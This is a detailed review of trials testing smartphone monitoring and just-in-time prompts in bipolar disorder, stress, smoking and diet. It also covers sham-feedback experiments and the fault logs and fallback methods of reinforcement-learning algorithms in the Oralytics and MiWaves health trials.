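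Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*, found no significant effect on depressive or manic symptoms. The trial had only half of the 258 patients planned, but its 95% confidence intervals still exclude an average improvement of more than about 0.8 points on the symptom scale for depression and 1.1 for mania. Both limits are below the three points that the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

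Monitored patients reported a better quality of life and less stress. In sub-analyses, they had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones, similar to the pattern in MONARCA I. The trial can't show whether the model predicted anything, because the intervention group included some patients without the model and the researchers kept adjusting the model during the trial.

RADMIS enrolled people who had just left a psychiatric hospital, when the risk of readmission is high. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2017) describes two planned trials, one of 200 patients with bipolar disorder and one of 200 with depression alone. The app used ratings and sensor data, and it added exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including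 clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023) summarises the group's first three trials in bipolar disorder. Patients with the app had a better quality of life, less stress and greater use of lithium, but no fewer depressive or manic symptoms. The increase in lithium use suggests that the system changed some patients' treatment.

SmartBipolar, the group's next trial, tested clinicians' feedback separately from the rest of the app. One group had the full app with clinical feedback, another had the same content without feedback, and the third only rated their mood. The difference in mood instability (how much patients' mood varied) was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.16 (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026). Feedback doesn't seem to have steadied patients' moods, though it could still have prevented some relapses, a separate outcome. All three groups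 rated their mood every day, so the trial can't show whether daily rating helps or harms.

The LiveWell app also relied on patients' own reports. According to Psychiatric News, patients check in daily on medication, sleep, routine and wellness, and a coach reviews the data and suggests what to do. 2 Minute Medicine's *Smartphone based self management intervention may decrease relapses* reports that the app made no overall difference to relapse but may have delayed it in low-risk patients.

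*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (2026) pooled six comparisons with 873 patients with bipolar disorder. Manic symptoms were 0.16 standard deviations lower with monitoring (95% confidence interval from 0.34 lower to 0.01 higher), and depressive symptoms were 0.08 lower (from 0.31 lower to 0.15 higher). A small benefit for manic symptoms is therefore quite possible, but a large average benefit for either manic or depressive symptoms is unlikely.

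### Trials that used automatic warnings

The German trial, run by the BipoLife consortium, is the clearest test of an automatic warning. *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system* (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. Every patient's phone recorded movement, calls, texts and screen use, and patients did not have to rate their mood. In only one group, the software emailed the clinic when it detected a warning sign. A psychiatrist then contacted the patient and decided whether an episode was developing.

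The alarm used fixed rules instead of machine learning. The software recorded eight measures, such as steps and outgoing calls, during four weeks of stable mood. It later raised an alarm if at least two measures stayed in the highest or lowest fifth of the patient's normal range for three days in a row. The researchers widened the thresholds by 5% after a false alarm and narrowed them by 10% after a missed episode.

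Chance alone would set off this alarm fairly often. If the measures and the days were all independent, each measure would have a 1.6% chance of staying in its top fifth or its bottom fifth for three days (2 × 0.2³). At least two of the eight would do so on about 0.7% of days, or 2.5 days a year, in a patient whose mood was stable. The real number is probably higher, because a quiet weekend at home reduces both steps and distance travelled. Patients qualified for the trial with three episodes in the past five years, so false alarms could easily outnumber real episodes. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm leads only to a call from a psychiatrist.

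Tundra Space's *Smartphone-based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs*, an entry in a directory of clinical studies, lists the trial as completed, but the trial's results don't seem to have been published. In November 2026 Ebner-Priemer, who helped design the trial, still cited only the protocol.

The Korean trial tested Circadian Rhythm for Mood (CRM), an app designed to stabilise the body clock. A Fitbit recorded sleep, activity and heart rate, and the phone measured light. The app calculated a rhythm score, used machine learning to forecast mood for the next three days, and advised users each day when to seek bright light. It also alerted them when their rhythms became less stable. The sham app looked the same but always recommended light three hours after waking.

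The Mental Elf reports that, over a year, the 38 analysed patients with the real app had 15 episodes and the 42 with the sham had 53. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate was 3.4 times as high with the sham. Nine of the 47 people in the real app group had dropped out, compared with four of the 46 in the sham group. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that dropouts from the real app group relapsed as often as sham users and that dropouts from the sham group never relapsed. The rate was still 1.75 times as high with the sham (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.88).

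This is much better evidence than a pilot study, but it comes from one small trial that also included people with major depression. The senior author co-founded the company behind the app, and the treating psychiatrists were also investigators. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes* also reports that the researchers couldn't reliably track medication changes, which may have affected relapse. The trial recorded only four manic episodes, so it provides almost no evidence about mania.

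The trial also does not show that the forecasts helped. Users received advice about light every day, so the app could have worked even if its forecasts were wrong. A trial could test this by giving both groups the same light advice and only one group the forecasts and alerts.

### Why promising pilots may have led to failed trials

Ebner-Priemer and colleagues argue that most studies were too short. Observational studies of emerging episodes most often lasted only 12 weeks. They estimate that a patient in MONARCA I or II had a less than 20% chance of a new episode during the trial. They recommend designing studies so that at least half of patients are expected to relapse, which in their own studies has meant more than 12 months.

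A trial is much more likely to detect a benefit from warnings when relapse is common under usual care. Suppose warnings halve the risk of relapse, and a trial gives them to 86 patients while 43 get usual care. The trial has roughly a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference if 20% of the usual-care group would relapse, and about an 80% chance if 50% would.

But the 20% figure depends on what counts as an episode. The MONARCA II protocol counted any score of 14 or more on a symptom scale, and was based on expected episode rates of 40% with the app and 50% without. By that definition, the trial had enough episodes for its sub-analyses to show differences, though in opposite directions for depression and mania. A trial can be too short to detect a benefit, but that doesn't explain an apparent increase in depressive episodes.

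Researchers also often don't know when an episode began. In bipolar studies, clinicians typically assess patients once a month. A diagnostic interview usually covers the previous two weeks, so half the time goes unassessed. Some symptom scales cover only four days, which leaves about 85% of days without ground truth. A model can't learn what happens in the week before an episode if its developers can't tell which week that was. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues therefore want studies that can classify every week as ill or well.

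Such studies are feasible. *Green space exposure predicts manic episodes in bipolar disorder* uses data from BipoSense, in which experts interviewed patients every two weeks for a year about the preceding 14 days. This let the researchers examine the last week before an episode separately from the week before that. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* (2025), which also used interviews every two weeks, recorded 50 episodes among 29 patients in a year. Of these patients, 22 (76%) had at least one episode, above the recommended 50%.

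An accuracy of 95% can mean little when episodes are this rare. The seven days before each of the 50 episodes add up to at most 350 of the 10,587 days of data, so a model that never predicted an episode in the coming week would be right on about 97% of days. By contrast, a model that checked patients weekly with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% would be very useful, because about 39% of its alarms would be correct, easily enough to justify a phone call.

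Ebner-Priemer and colleagues also blame the choice of signals. Researchers have used whatever was easy to collect, such as unanswered calls or the amount of data sent over Wi-Fi, even when it had little to do with the symptoms of mania or depression. Words spoken per minute would be better, because fast and pressured speech is a diagnostic criterion for mania. Chance findings are also likely, because one standard set contains 6,552 features of the voice alone. Data leakage may inflate accuracy further.

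Even a good model may not suit a short trial. Lim, Jeong and colleagues predict episodes from sleep data alone in *Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients*, but they train their models on each patient's sleep history and past episodes. Someone who joins a six-month trial while well may have no recorded episodes for such a model to learn from. *A systematic exploration of digital biomarkers for the detection of depressive episodes* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should validate the signals before testing whether using them improves outcomes.

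### Other explanations, and how to test them

Poor signals and badly dated episodes can explain why a model fails, but MONARCA I failed without using a model. SmartBipolar measured an outcome that doesn't require anyone to relapse, and found no benefit from clinical feedback. Either something else contributed to these results, or the responses would have been inadequate even with perfect predictions.

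To find out whether the predictions were wrong, researchers need accurately dated episodes from patients whose alarms nobody acts on. Otherwise, a correct alarm that led to successful prevention would look like a false one. The BipoLife control group could provide these episodes, because the phones collected the same data in both groups and the researchers could work out afterwards when alarms would have gone off. However, monthly interviews will make the dates of the episodes less precise than they should be.

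Staff may also have ignored correct warnings or acted on them too late. The MONARCA II nurse checked the data two or three times a week, so a warning could go unseen for days while an episode was developing. Clinicians may agree to act on a warning and then not do so, as often happened with the suicide alerts at Vanderbilt. A trial should therefore record when each warning was issued, when somebody reached the patient and whether treatment changed.

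If staff responded promptly to correct warnings and patients still relapsed, the response was inadequate. Some evidence suggests that early action can work. The BipoLife consortium cites a Cochrane review which found that teaching patients to recognise and manage early warning signs, alongside other psychological treatment, delayed the next episode. But what patients do after training may work better than a call from a nurse. Researchers could test the response by randomising what happens after each alarm, for example an urgent appointment or usual care, and comparing how many episodes follow.

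The most worrying possibility is that monitoring itself makes some people more depressed. Mühlbauer and colleagues suspect that entering symptoms daily makes patients dwell on them, which is one reason their trial avoided self-ratings. The sub-analyses of both MONARCA trials fit this idea. But monitored patients in MONARCA II reported less stress, and the pooled trials show no increase in depressive symptoms. In MONARCA I, monitoring had no detectable effect on the rise in the stress hormone cortisol after waking, though that analysis included only 67 patients. Daily ratings might also make people better at noticing and describing low mood, so they score higher in interviews without feeling worse.

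To separate these effects, a trial would need to compare a group with no monitoring, a group with sensors only and a group with daily ratings, without giving feedback to any of them. Blinded interviewers could compare mood across the groups. The unmonitored group would need interviews as often as the others, because a group with fewer interviews would appear to have fewer episodes.

Frequent interviews and daily questions are hard to sustain for the year or more that such research requires. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues describe GEMCO, a 24-month study of depression and bipolar disorder in which patients answer only one question about their mood each day. When the answers suggest that an episode may be starting, the system adds questions and can arrange a face-to-face interview. This could date episodes much more precisely than monthly ratings do, if patients keep answering the daily question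 as they become ill.

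## Experiments on prompts timed by a predicted state and on false feedback

The relapse trials compared groups of patients over months, so when one failed, it was hard to tell whether the prediction or the response was at fault. Prompts are easier to study because an app can send several a day. In a micro-randomised trial, software repeatedly decides at random whether to send a participant a prompt, and researchers compare what happens over the next minutes or hours. Each participant provides many moments with and without a prompt, so even a fairly small trial can detect modest effects. These effects are short-term, so researchers still need an ordinary trial to find out whether the prompts improve long-term health.

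### Whether a prompt helps, and whether the prediction helps

*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) addresses whether a stress-management prompt has an effect on people who are quitting smoking, and whether it has an effect when they are stressed. Anyone evaluating a tool that relies on predictions also has to show that its prompts help more when the model detects stress than when it doesn't. The table gives invented probabilities that someone is stressed during the next two hours.

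| | With a prompt | Without a prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model detects stress | 40% | 50% | 10 points lower |
| Model detects no stress | 18% | 20% | 2 points lower |

Here the prompt helps whether or not the model detects stress, but by 8 points more when it does. If the prompt helped by 6 points either way, it would still be worth sending, but the detector would add nothing and a simple timer would work as well. The moments without a prompt are essential to the comparison because people at a peak of stress usually calm down anyway.

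Minutes of stress are rarer than calm ones, so a trial that gave every minute the same chance of a prompt would send few prompts during stress. A stratified trial instead sets a separate prompt probability for each state.

Errors by the detector make the second question much harder to answer. Suppose an exercise lowers the chance of later stress by 10 points in people who are stressed and does nothing for anyone else. If 60% of the moments the model flags are stressful, and 20% of the others are, the measured effect will be 6 points at flagged moments and 2 points at the others. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so a trial would need roughly six times as much data to detect it. If a trial finds no advantage for predicted moments, timing may not matter, or the detector may just be poor.

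### Prompts triggered by the heart

*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, 2025) reports two preregistered trials that compared prompts sent at random times with prompts triggered by a drop in heart rate variability that movement couldn't explain. Participants first wore a chest sensor for 12 hours so that the software could learn how each person's heart rate variability normally changed with movement. Over three later days, the software sent a prompt whenever variability had been well below the expected level for 13 of the past 28 minutes. After every prompt, triggered or random, participants rated their stress and rumination, did a one-minute exercise, and rated both again.

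One trial used slow breathing at six breaths a minute. In the other, participants either paid attention to their breath or focused on a nearby object, in random order.

| | Slow-breathing trial | Attention trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 60 | 50 |
| Participants who got any triggered prompt | 20 | 44 |
| Average number of triggered prompts | 4.1 | 14.4 |
| Fall in stress after the exercise (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
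| Fall in rumination after the exercise (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Larger fall after triggered prompts? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Larger rise in heart rate variability after triggered prompts? | Yes | Yes |

Neither trial included moments when people were prompted and did no exercise, although Schwerdtfeger calls both micro-randomised. The falls in stress and rumination could therefore come from the exercises, from any one-minute break, or from answering the same questions twice in quick succession. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Attending to the breath rather than to an object made no significant difference to either rating, which suggests that the content of the exercise mattered little.

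The trials found no evidence that the trigger reduced felt stress more than random timing did, but they don't rule out such a benefit. In the slow-breathing trial, two thirds of participants never received a triggered prompt. The reported P-value for stress implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.15 points in favour of the trigger to 0.19 points against it. An advantage of 0.15 points would more than double the average benefit. The participants were also healthy, mostly students, and not very stressed to begin with, so their ratings had little room to fall.

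The attention trial is more informative because most people in it received triggered prompts. The type of prompt had no significant effect on either rating, so the trial gives no evidence that people felt worse at triggered moments than at random ones. This is consistent with other studies, which found a weak link between heart signals and felt stress. If the trigger doesn't detect when people feel stressed, it can hardly improve the timing of help for felt stress.

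In the slow-breathing trial, heart rate variability was about 30% lower before a triggered prompt than before a random one, after adjustment for movement. It rose more after triggered prompts, but in the ten minutes after the exercise it was still about 21% lower than after random ones. Some of that rise would have happened without the exercise, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a more normal one. To check, the researchers looked at drops that met the trigger's criteria but hadn't led to a prompt, and found that variability recovered less after those. However, the software blocked new triggers for an hour after each triggered prompt, so many of the unprompted drops probably came soon after an exercise. Deciding at random whether to respond to each drop would have made a fairer comparison.

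### Detectors that missed the moments they were built for

In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) tried to test prompts sent when smokers most needed them. For two weeks around their quit date, 38 smokers wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors. One algorithm was meant to detect negative mood from heartbeat and breathing, and another to detect smoking from breathing and hand movements. Both when the algorithms detected these states and when they didn't, the software randomly sent a short mindfulness or motivational message or sent nothing. A survey followed about half the time.

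The algorithms almost never detected negative mood or smoking, even though the researchers had tested the app extensively before the trial. Participants completed only 6 surveys after detected negative mood and 5 after detected smoking, together less than 2% of all surveys. The mood algorithm was too strict, and the smoking algorithm had the wrong settings for the orientation of the wrist sensors.

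Both algorithms had done reasonably well in earlier field studies. *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) uses the mood algorithm to detect stress and reports median F1 scores for it of 0.65 to 0.72 against people's own reports. The smoking algorithm had detected 87.5% of smoking episodes in people who had just quit, with one false alarm for every six days of wear. Good results in an accuracy study therefore don't guarantee that a detector will work once installed in a new system. This kind of failure would also be hard for a user to notice, because the app still sent messages, though not at the moments it was designed for.

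Vinci and colleagues instead analysed the moments that the software had classed as free of negative mood or smoking, using only the 16 people who had worn the sensors and completed the exercises often enough. In the final week, negative mood averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a message and 2.07 without one. This was the only significant result among 27 comparisons (nine outcomes in three periods), when about one would be expected by chance. At best, it suggests that messages help slightly when the detector has found nothing wrong. Even that is uncertain, because a detector that misses most bad moments will class some of them as good.

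At the end of treatment, tests confirmed that 13 of the 38 participants had stopped smoking. All of them had also received counselling and nicotine replacement, and the trial had no control group, so this result isn't evidence that the messages helped.

### Sense2Stop and the dietary-lapse trial

Sense2Stop is better designed to test whether a stress detector improves the timing of prompts. Battalio and colleagues planned to enrol 75 smokers and, for ten days after they quit, randomise both stressed and unstressed minutes to a prompt or no prompt. Until a participant smoked again, the software would send an average of three prompts a day, split evenly between the two states. The researchers expected prompts to reduce stress and smoking over the next two hours, with a larger effect when the person was stressed. They recognised that prompts might instead work less well during stress, because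 stress may leave people less able to take in help.

Data collection ended in 2019, but the results for these hypotheses don't seem to have been published. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because the algorithm that classifies minutes as stressed also measures the main outcome. The algorithm relies partly on breathing, so a breathing exercise could lower its stress score without making anyone feel better. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers based the sample size on earlier sensor studies and didn't calculate how many people they needed to detect a difference between stressed and unstressed moments.

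*Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* gives some support for the idea behind the trial. It describes models fitted to data from 45 smokers who wore the same kind of sensors before a quit attempt. When the researchers simulated an episode of stress, the odds of smoking rose for every participant, immediately for some and after a delay for others. An episode of stress may therefore be a good time to help, but the best moment within it probably differs from person to person.

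*Optimizing a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Improve Dietary Adherence* describes a trial on dietary lapses during treatment for obesity. A machine-learning model uses people's survey answers to predict when they are about to break their diet. At those moments, the software randomly selects what they receive, and the options include four interventions based on different theories of behaviour. The trial has finished recruiting, with about 204 participants, but its results don't seem to be available yet. They should show which interventions work when the model predicts a lapse, but not whether the predictions are needed, because the trial doesn't test the same interventions at moments of low predicted risk.

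Preventing lapses may also have less effect on weight than it appears to. In *Examination of the relationship between lapses and weight loss*, Goldstein, Brick and Thomas found no significant association between weekly lapses and weight loss among users of OnTrack, an app of the same kind. The expected association appeared only among people who completed fewer surveys and interventions. Perhaps the most diligent users recorded more of their lapses and also lost more weight, which would hide a real link. Researchers therefore can't yet assume that a prompt that reduces reported lapses also reduces weight.

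### Favourable and mixed results

The most encouraging result on smoking comes from Quit Sense, an app that learns where a person smokes. Before quitting, users report each cigarette, and the app draws a virtual boundary around every place where they smoke more than once. After the quit date, it may send advice when they have spent at least five minutes inside one of these boundaries. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, Naughton, Hope and colleagues (2023) randomised 209 smokers to receive a link to the National Health Service's stop-smoking website, either alone or with an invitation to install the app.

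After six months, saliva tests had confirmed sustained abstinence in 11.5% of the app group (12 of 104 people) and 2.9% of the other group (3 of 105). The odds of confirmed abstinence were 4.4 times as high with the app (confidence interval 1.2 to 16). But among people who said they had quit, 52% of the app group returned a usable saliva sample, compared with 19% of the other group. If the other group had also returned 52% and every extra sample had confirmed abstinence, about 8 people in that group would have been confirmed abstinent, compared with 12 in the app group. By people's own reports, 24.0% of the app group and 15.2% of the other group had quit, a difference that could be due to chance.

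At six weeks, Naughton and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in abstinence, cravings or the use of strategies to avoid smoking. Half of those who installed the app used it for ten days or less. The trial took place during the pandemic, when people spent less time in the places where they usually smoked, so the app had fewer chances to help. The results justify a larger trial but don't show that location triggers work, because the app also offered daily messages, progress tracking and a library of advice, and nobody received the same content at random times.

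A trial of slow breathing for anxiety had mixed results. Lachowicz, Houben and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Slow-Paced Breathing as a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Anxiety*, randomised 80 adults with mild anxiety symptoms to breathing exercises or no intervention. The app used people's own reports instead of a sensor, and prompted an exercise when someone reported more anxiety or repetitive negative thinking. Both fell substantially from just before the exercise to just after it, but by the next survey only the repetitive thinking was still lower. At the end of the study, the exercise group remembered less anxiety, but their average anxiety in daily life was no better than the control group's. Participants knew whether they had been given exercises, which could have affected how they remembered the period.

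Choosing the right exercise may be more useful than choosing the right moment. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports that stress fell by an average of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale after exercises matched to the person and situation, and by 0.39 points after exercises chosen at random. A model that estimates someone's situation could therefore help choose exercises even if it doesn't improve the timing of prompts.

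A larger study, *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Bögemann, Krause and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 215 students in Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and Poland, and analysed data from 176. Ten times a day, a phone prompted the students to report how they felt, and a wristband measured their pulse and skin conductance. Software combined the reports and measurements into a stress score. If the score was above the student's personal threshold, the phone offered a short exercise in either reinterpreting a bad event or imagining a pleasant one.

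The researchers wanted to trigger three exercises a day, but the software triggered an average of 1.6 because it couldn't calculate a score without a survey answer, and students answered only 43% of the surveys. The response rate fell from 55% in the first week to 36% in the last. Students completed 43% of the exercises they were offered, or about 0.7 a day. Wristband data were missing for about a third of the answered surveys, and in those cases the software used the survey alone to decide whether to trigger an exercise.

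Bögemann and colleagues report that pulse, skin conductance and negative mood were all higher when the software triggered an exercise. Because the stress score was calculated from those same measures, this confirms that the software followed its rule but isn't independent evidence that it detected stress accurately. To keep students in practice, the researchers deliberately set each threshold so that about 40% of the moments in an ordinary week would count as stressful. Even a calm person would therefore get regular prompts. That makes sense for a training programme, but telling users that every prompt meant stress would be misleading.

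Students rated the apps about 4 out of 7 for helping them use their skills in stressful periods. One complained that the constant notifications and surveys "caused a feeling of stress". A later paper is meant to address whether the exercises improved mental health.

*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes another trial, which has enrolled 213 people. One group gets standard material on managing stress, and the other gets the same material plus exercises timed by personal signs of risk. The trial can show whether adding timed exercises helps, but like the Quit Sense trial, it has no group that gets the exercises at other times.

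### Telling people something false about their own state

In all of these trials, researchers tried to help people at the right moment. In a few other experiments, researchers gave people false information about their bodies to see how the information itself affected them.

In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia a sleep-tracking watch and then told them, at random, that they had slept well or badly. Those told they had slept badly reported worse mood, less alertness and more sleepiness during the day. Because the experiment compared good feedback with bad, it can't show how much of the difference came from bad feedback doing harm and how much from good feedback helping.

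False feedback can affect performance as well as feelings. In *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning* (2014), Draganich and Erdal led students to see REM sleep as a sign of sleep quality. After a sham measurement, they told some students that they had spent more of the night than average in REM sleep, and others that they had spent less. Students who were told they had spent less did worse on a demanding test of attention. The students' own opinions of how they had slept didn't predict their scores.

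The closest evidence for stress comes from *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018), in which people saw real readings of their skin conductance under different labels. Their judgements of their own emotions shifted towards the label, and some trusted the system over their own feelings. False feedback can also calm people. *EmotionCheck* (Costa and colleagues, 2016) tested a wristband that vibrated like a slow pulse, and people who believed the vibration was their own heartbeat became less anxious.

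### How far this applies to real false alarms

The sham experiments show that a wrong reading can do harm when people believe it. They probably overstate the harm of a typical false alarm, because the researchers designed the feedback to be believed. People with insomnia may also be especially sensitive to bad news about their sleep. A user who gets a stress alert while watching a comedy can see that it is wrong, and will probably stop believing the alerts after several like it. Sleep scores are harder to check because people cannot observe their own sleep, so wrong scores may influence them for longer.

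The effect of an error also depends on whether the tool makes a claim or only offers help. Schwerdtfeger's random prompts were needless, at least by the sensor's standard, and people in the slow-breathing trial received about 45 prompts in three days, most of them random. Their stress ratings still fell slightly after the exercises. A needless one-minute breathing exercise therefore seems harmless at the time, although participants ignored or dismissed 22% of prompts in that trial and 36% in the attention trial. Three days is too short to show whether people would eventually ignore the prompts they needed.

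A tool could avoid false claims by offering exercises without giving a reason, but users may not accept that. In *I Don't Like Being Told Just What to Do*, Ulloa, Kamali and colleagues held design sessions with 20 pregnant people about an imaginary tool that would use sensors and surveys to predict the next day's stress. Participants were interested, but they wanted to understand how the tool worked and to fit it around their lives. They also wanted to see it learning from them, and they wanted it to distinguish between failing to follow a suggestion and choosing not to. That distinction matters for safety because someone who declines an exercise may be correcting a false alarm. Software that treats every refusal as poor engagement would lose the correction and might send more prompts.

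A reasonable compromise is to state only the measurement and let the user interpret it. For example, experts wanted the EmBot chatbot to mention a raised heart rate.

This works less well for forecasts. A person can't check today whether tomorrow will be stressful, and someone who expects a bad day may sleep worse or cancel plans, which could help make the forecast come true. Ulloa and colleagues used storyboards, so none of their participants experienced a wrong prediction, and the sham experiments gave false readings of the present or the previous night rather than forecasts. A micro-randomised trial could test the effect of the claim by offering the same exercise at each prompt and randomising whether the message mentions stress. If people felt worse when the message mentioned stress, developers would have a good reason to leave the word out.

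## Operating records of learning algorithms in health trials

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers usually set the chance of a prompt in advance. In some newer trials, software changes that chance while people are using the app. The software uses online reinforcement learning, in which it tries an action, records a score called the reward, and then favours actions that have scored higher. This may suit people better than a fixed rule, but a fault can affect later decisions as well as the current one. Researchers have published detailed records of the faults they found in two such trials, Oralytics and MiWaves.

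### How the algorithm decides

Suppose an app can send a reminder an hour before someone usually brushes their teeth. It might decide like this:

1. Observe the state. It is evening, and the person has brushed badly this week and didn't open the app yesterday.
2. Draw from the current estimate. Earlier data suggest that a reminder in this state adds 5 seconds of brushing, give or take 10 (the standard deviation). The software picks a random value from that bell curve, which will be above zero 69% of the time.
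3. Act. The value is +12, so the software sends the reminder. A negative value would have meant no reminder.
4. Record the response. The person brushes for 110 seconds, 20 more than the 90 expected without a reminder.
5. Update. Brushing times vary a lot (here with a standard deviation of 40 seconds), so one evening is weak evidence. The estimate rises from 5 to 5.9 seconds, and the chance of a reminder in this state rises to 73%.

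This method is called Thompson sampling. If 50 reminders in the same state added an average of 10 seconds, the chance would reach 96%. Oralytics and MiWaves used a smoothed version that kept the chance between 20% and 80%.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for keeping some randomness in an algorithm's decisions. The algorithm can continue to learn because it keeps trying both options. After the trial, researchers can also compare moments with and without a prompt, which is hard if nearly everyone in a given state got one. But randomness also means that some decisions go against the evidence. Over the 140 decisions that each person had in Oralytics, someone whom prompts never helped would still get at least 28 prompts on average.

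### Oralytics and MiWaves

The main account of both trials is *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Neither trial had a control group.

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better tooth-brushing in people at risk of dental disease | Less cannabis use in people aged 18 to 25 |
| Participants | 79, from dental clinics in Los Angeles | 122, from across the United States |
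| Dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
| Time in the trial | 70 days | 30 days |
| Decision times | Two a day, an hour before usual brushing times | Two a day, after a short survey |
| State | Time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, app use the day before | Time of day, recent cannabis use, recent engagement |
| Reward | Seconds of brushing, minus a penalty for too many prompts | Engagement with the app, from 0 to 3 |
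| Updates | Weekly | Daily |

In both trials, the algorithm decided only whether to send a prompt. Other software picked the content at random from a fixed pool.

### The faults they logged

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) lists the faults that affected the Oralytics algorithm between October 2023 and February 2024.

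| Fault | Occasions | Participants affected per day | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | 2, each over two days | 23 or 24 | The app used a stored schedule |
| The algorithm couldn't read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Each prompt had a 50% chance |
| Data on app use didn't arrive | 2, lasting six days and two days | 1 | The update left out the affected data |

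These faults add up to about 109 person-days, or 2% of the trial. One cause was that, as more people joined, the algorithm requested data more often than another part of the system allowed, and got empty replies. The team hadn't found the cause of the database failures when it wrote its first report.

Two faults outside this list were probably more damaging. In one, the software that coordinates the system didn't wait long enough for everyone's schedule and sent some participants blank ones. Staff discovered this only because a dashboard showed that very few people had prompts scheduled, and developers fixed it the next business day. In the other, an engineering error corrupted the saved data of 7 of the 79 participants (9%), whom the researchers had to leave out of their analysis. Some brushing data was also lost because the toothbrush had no memory and couldn't always connect.

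MiWaves had a fault on its first day. Staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the system did not remove them from the algorithm's list, so one participant could get the decision meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Later, the server ran short of memory twice, which crashed the algorithm and its database. One crash interrupted a daily update, so the algorithm used the previous day's rules until the next update succeeded.

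Another MiWaves fault began when participants travelled to a different time zone and missed a survey. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report that the system then had no data for that decision. This happened at fewer than 3% of decision times, but it also stopped the algorithm from updating the time of day for that person, so later decisions used the wrong time until the developers fixed the error.

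### Severity levels and fallback methods

Both teams sorted possible problems into three levels before their trials and decided how to respond to each.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants have a bad experience, or the data become unusable | Far too many or too few prompts | Fix at once |
| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or use its latest rules | Data on a person's current state don't arrive | Fix, but less urgently |
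| Green | Later analysis could go wrong if nobody records the event | Nobody documents a repair after a crash | Document it |

The Oralytics developers had little time to build their monitoring system and used broad checks, so they spent longer tracing each fault. MiWaves had more specific checks, with automatic emails. After the memory crashes, its developers added a red alert for low memory. The alert went off once more during the trial, which led them to add memory.

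According to the 2024 report, the MiWaves monitoring system was meant to raise a red alert if anyone got a prompt at more than 80% of decision times in seven days, or got none at more than 80%. With 14 decisions a week, either condition requires at least 12 decisions to be the same. If each decision had an independent 50% chance of producing a prompt, this would happen in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 people over four weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report detecting no unreasonable number of prompts in either trial. The check may have used different limits in practice, or it may have missed cases. Developers can test whether a monitoring system misses problems by feeding it known faults before a trial, and a long period without alerts isn't reassuring until they have done so.

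Fallback methods are procedures, fixed in advance, that take over when something fails. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days, so that the phone could continue with the last schedule it had received if the server went down. For the current day, the schedule used the person's actual state. For the next two weeks, it used the latest brushing data and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app, since opening it would have fetched a newer schedule. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent.

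If the software couldn't build a schedule at all, it gave every prompt a 50% chance of being sent. MiWaves had no stored schedules, but its coordinating software also switched to 50% if the algorithm didn't respond. When an update failed, MiWaves kept the last working rules. Oralytics stored faulty data but didn't learn from them.

Oralytics used all three of its fallback methods, and MiWaves used its own in response to three yellow issues. These fallbacks kept prompts going without improvised changes to the trial. But a fallback works only if the system detects the failure. The stored schedules didn't protect people from the blank schedules, presumably because the app treated a blank schedule as a valid new one. No fallback could restore data that the system had failed to save.

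### How learning can go wrong when the software works

Trella and colleagues define a yellow issue as a technical failure, such as malformed data. Their definition excludes poor starting estimates, distribution shift and inefficient learning, so an algorithm can learn the wrong thing without triggering an alert.

The algorithm's reward may be a poor measure of what the tool is meant to achieve. MiWaves based the reward on engagement with the app, on the assumption that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm could increase its reward all month without reducing anyone's cannabis use.

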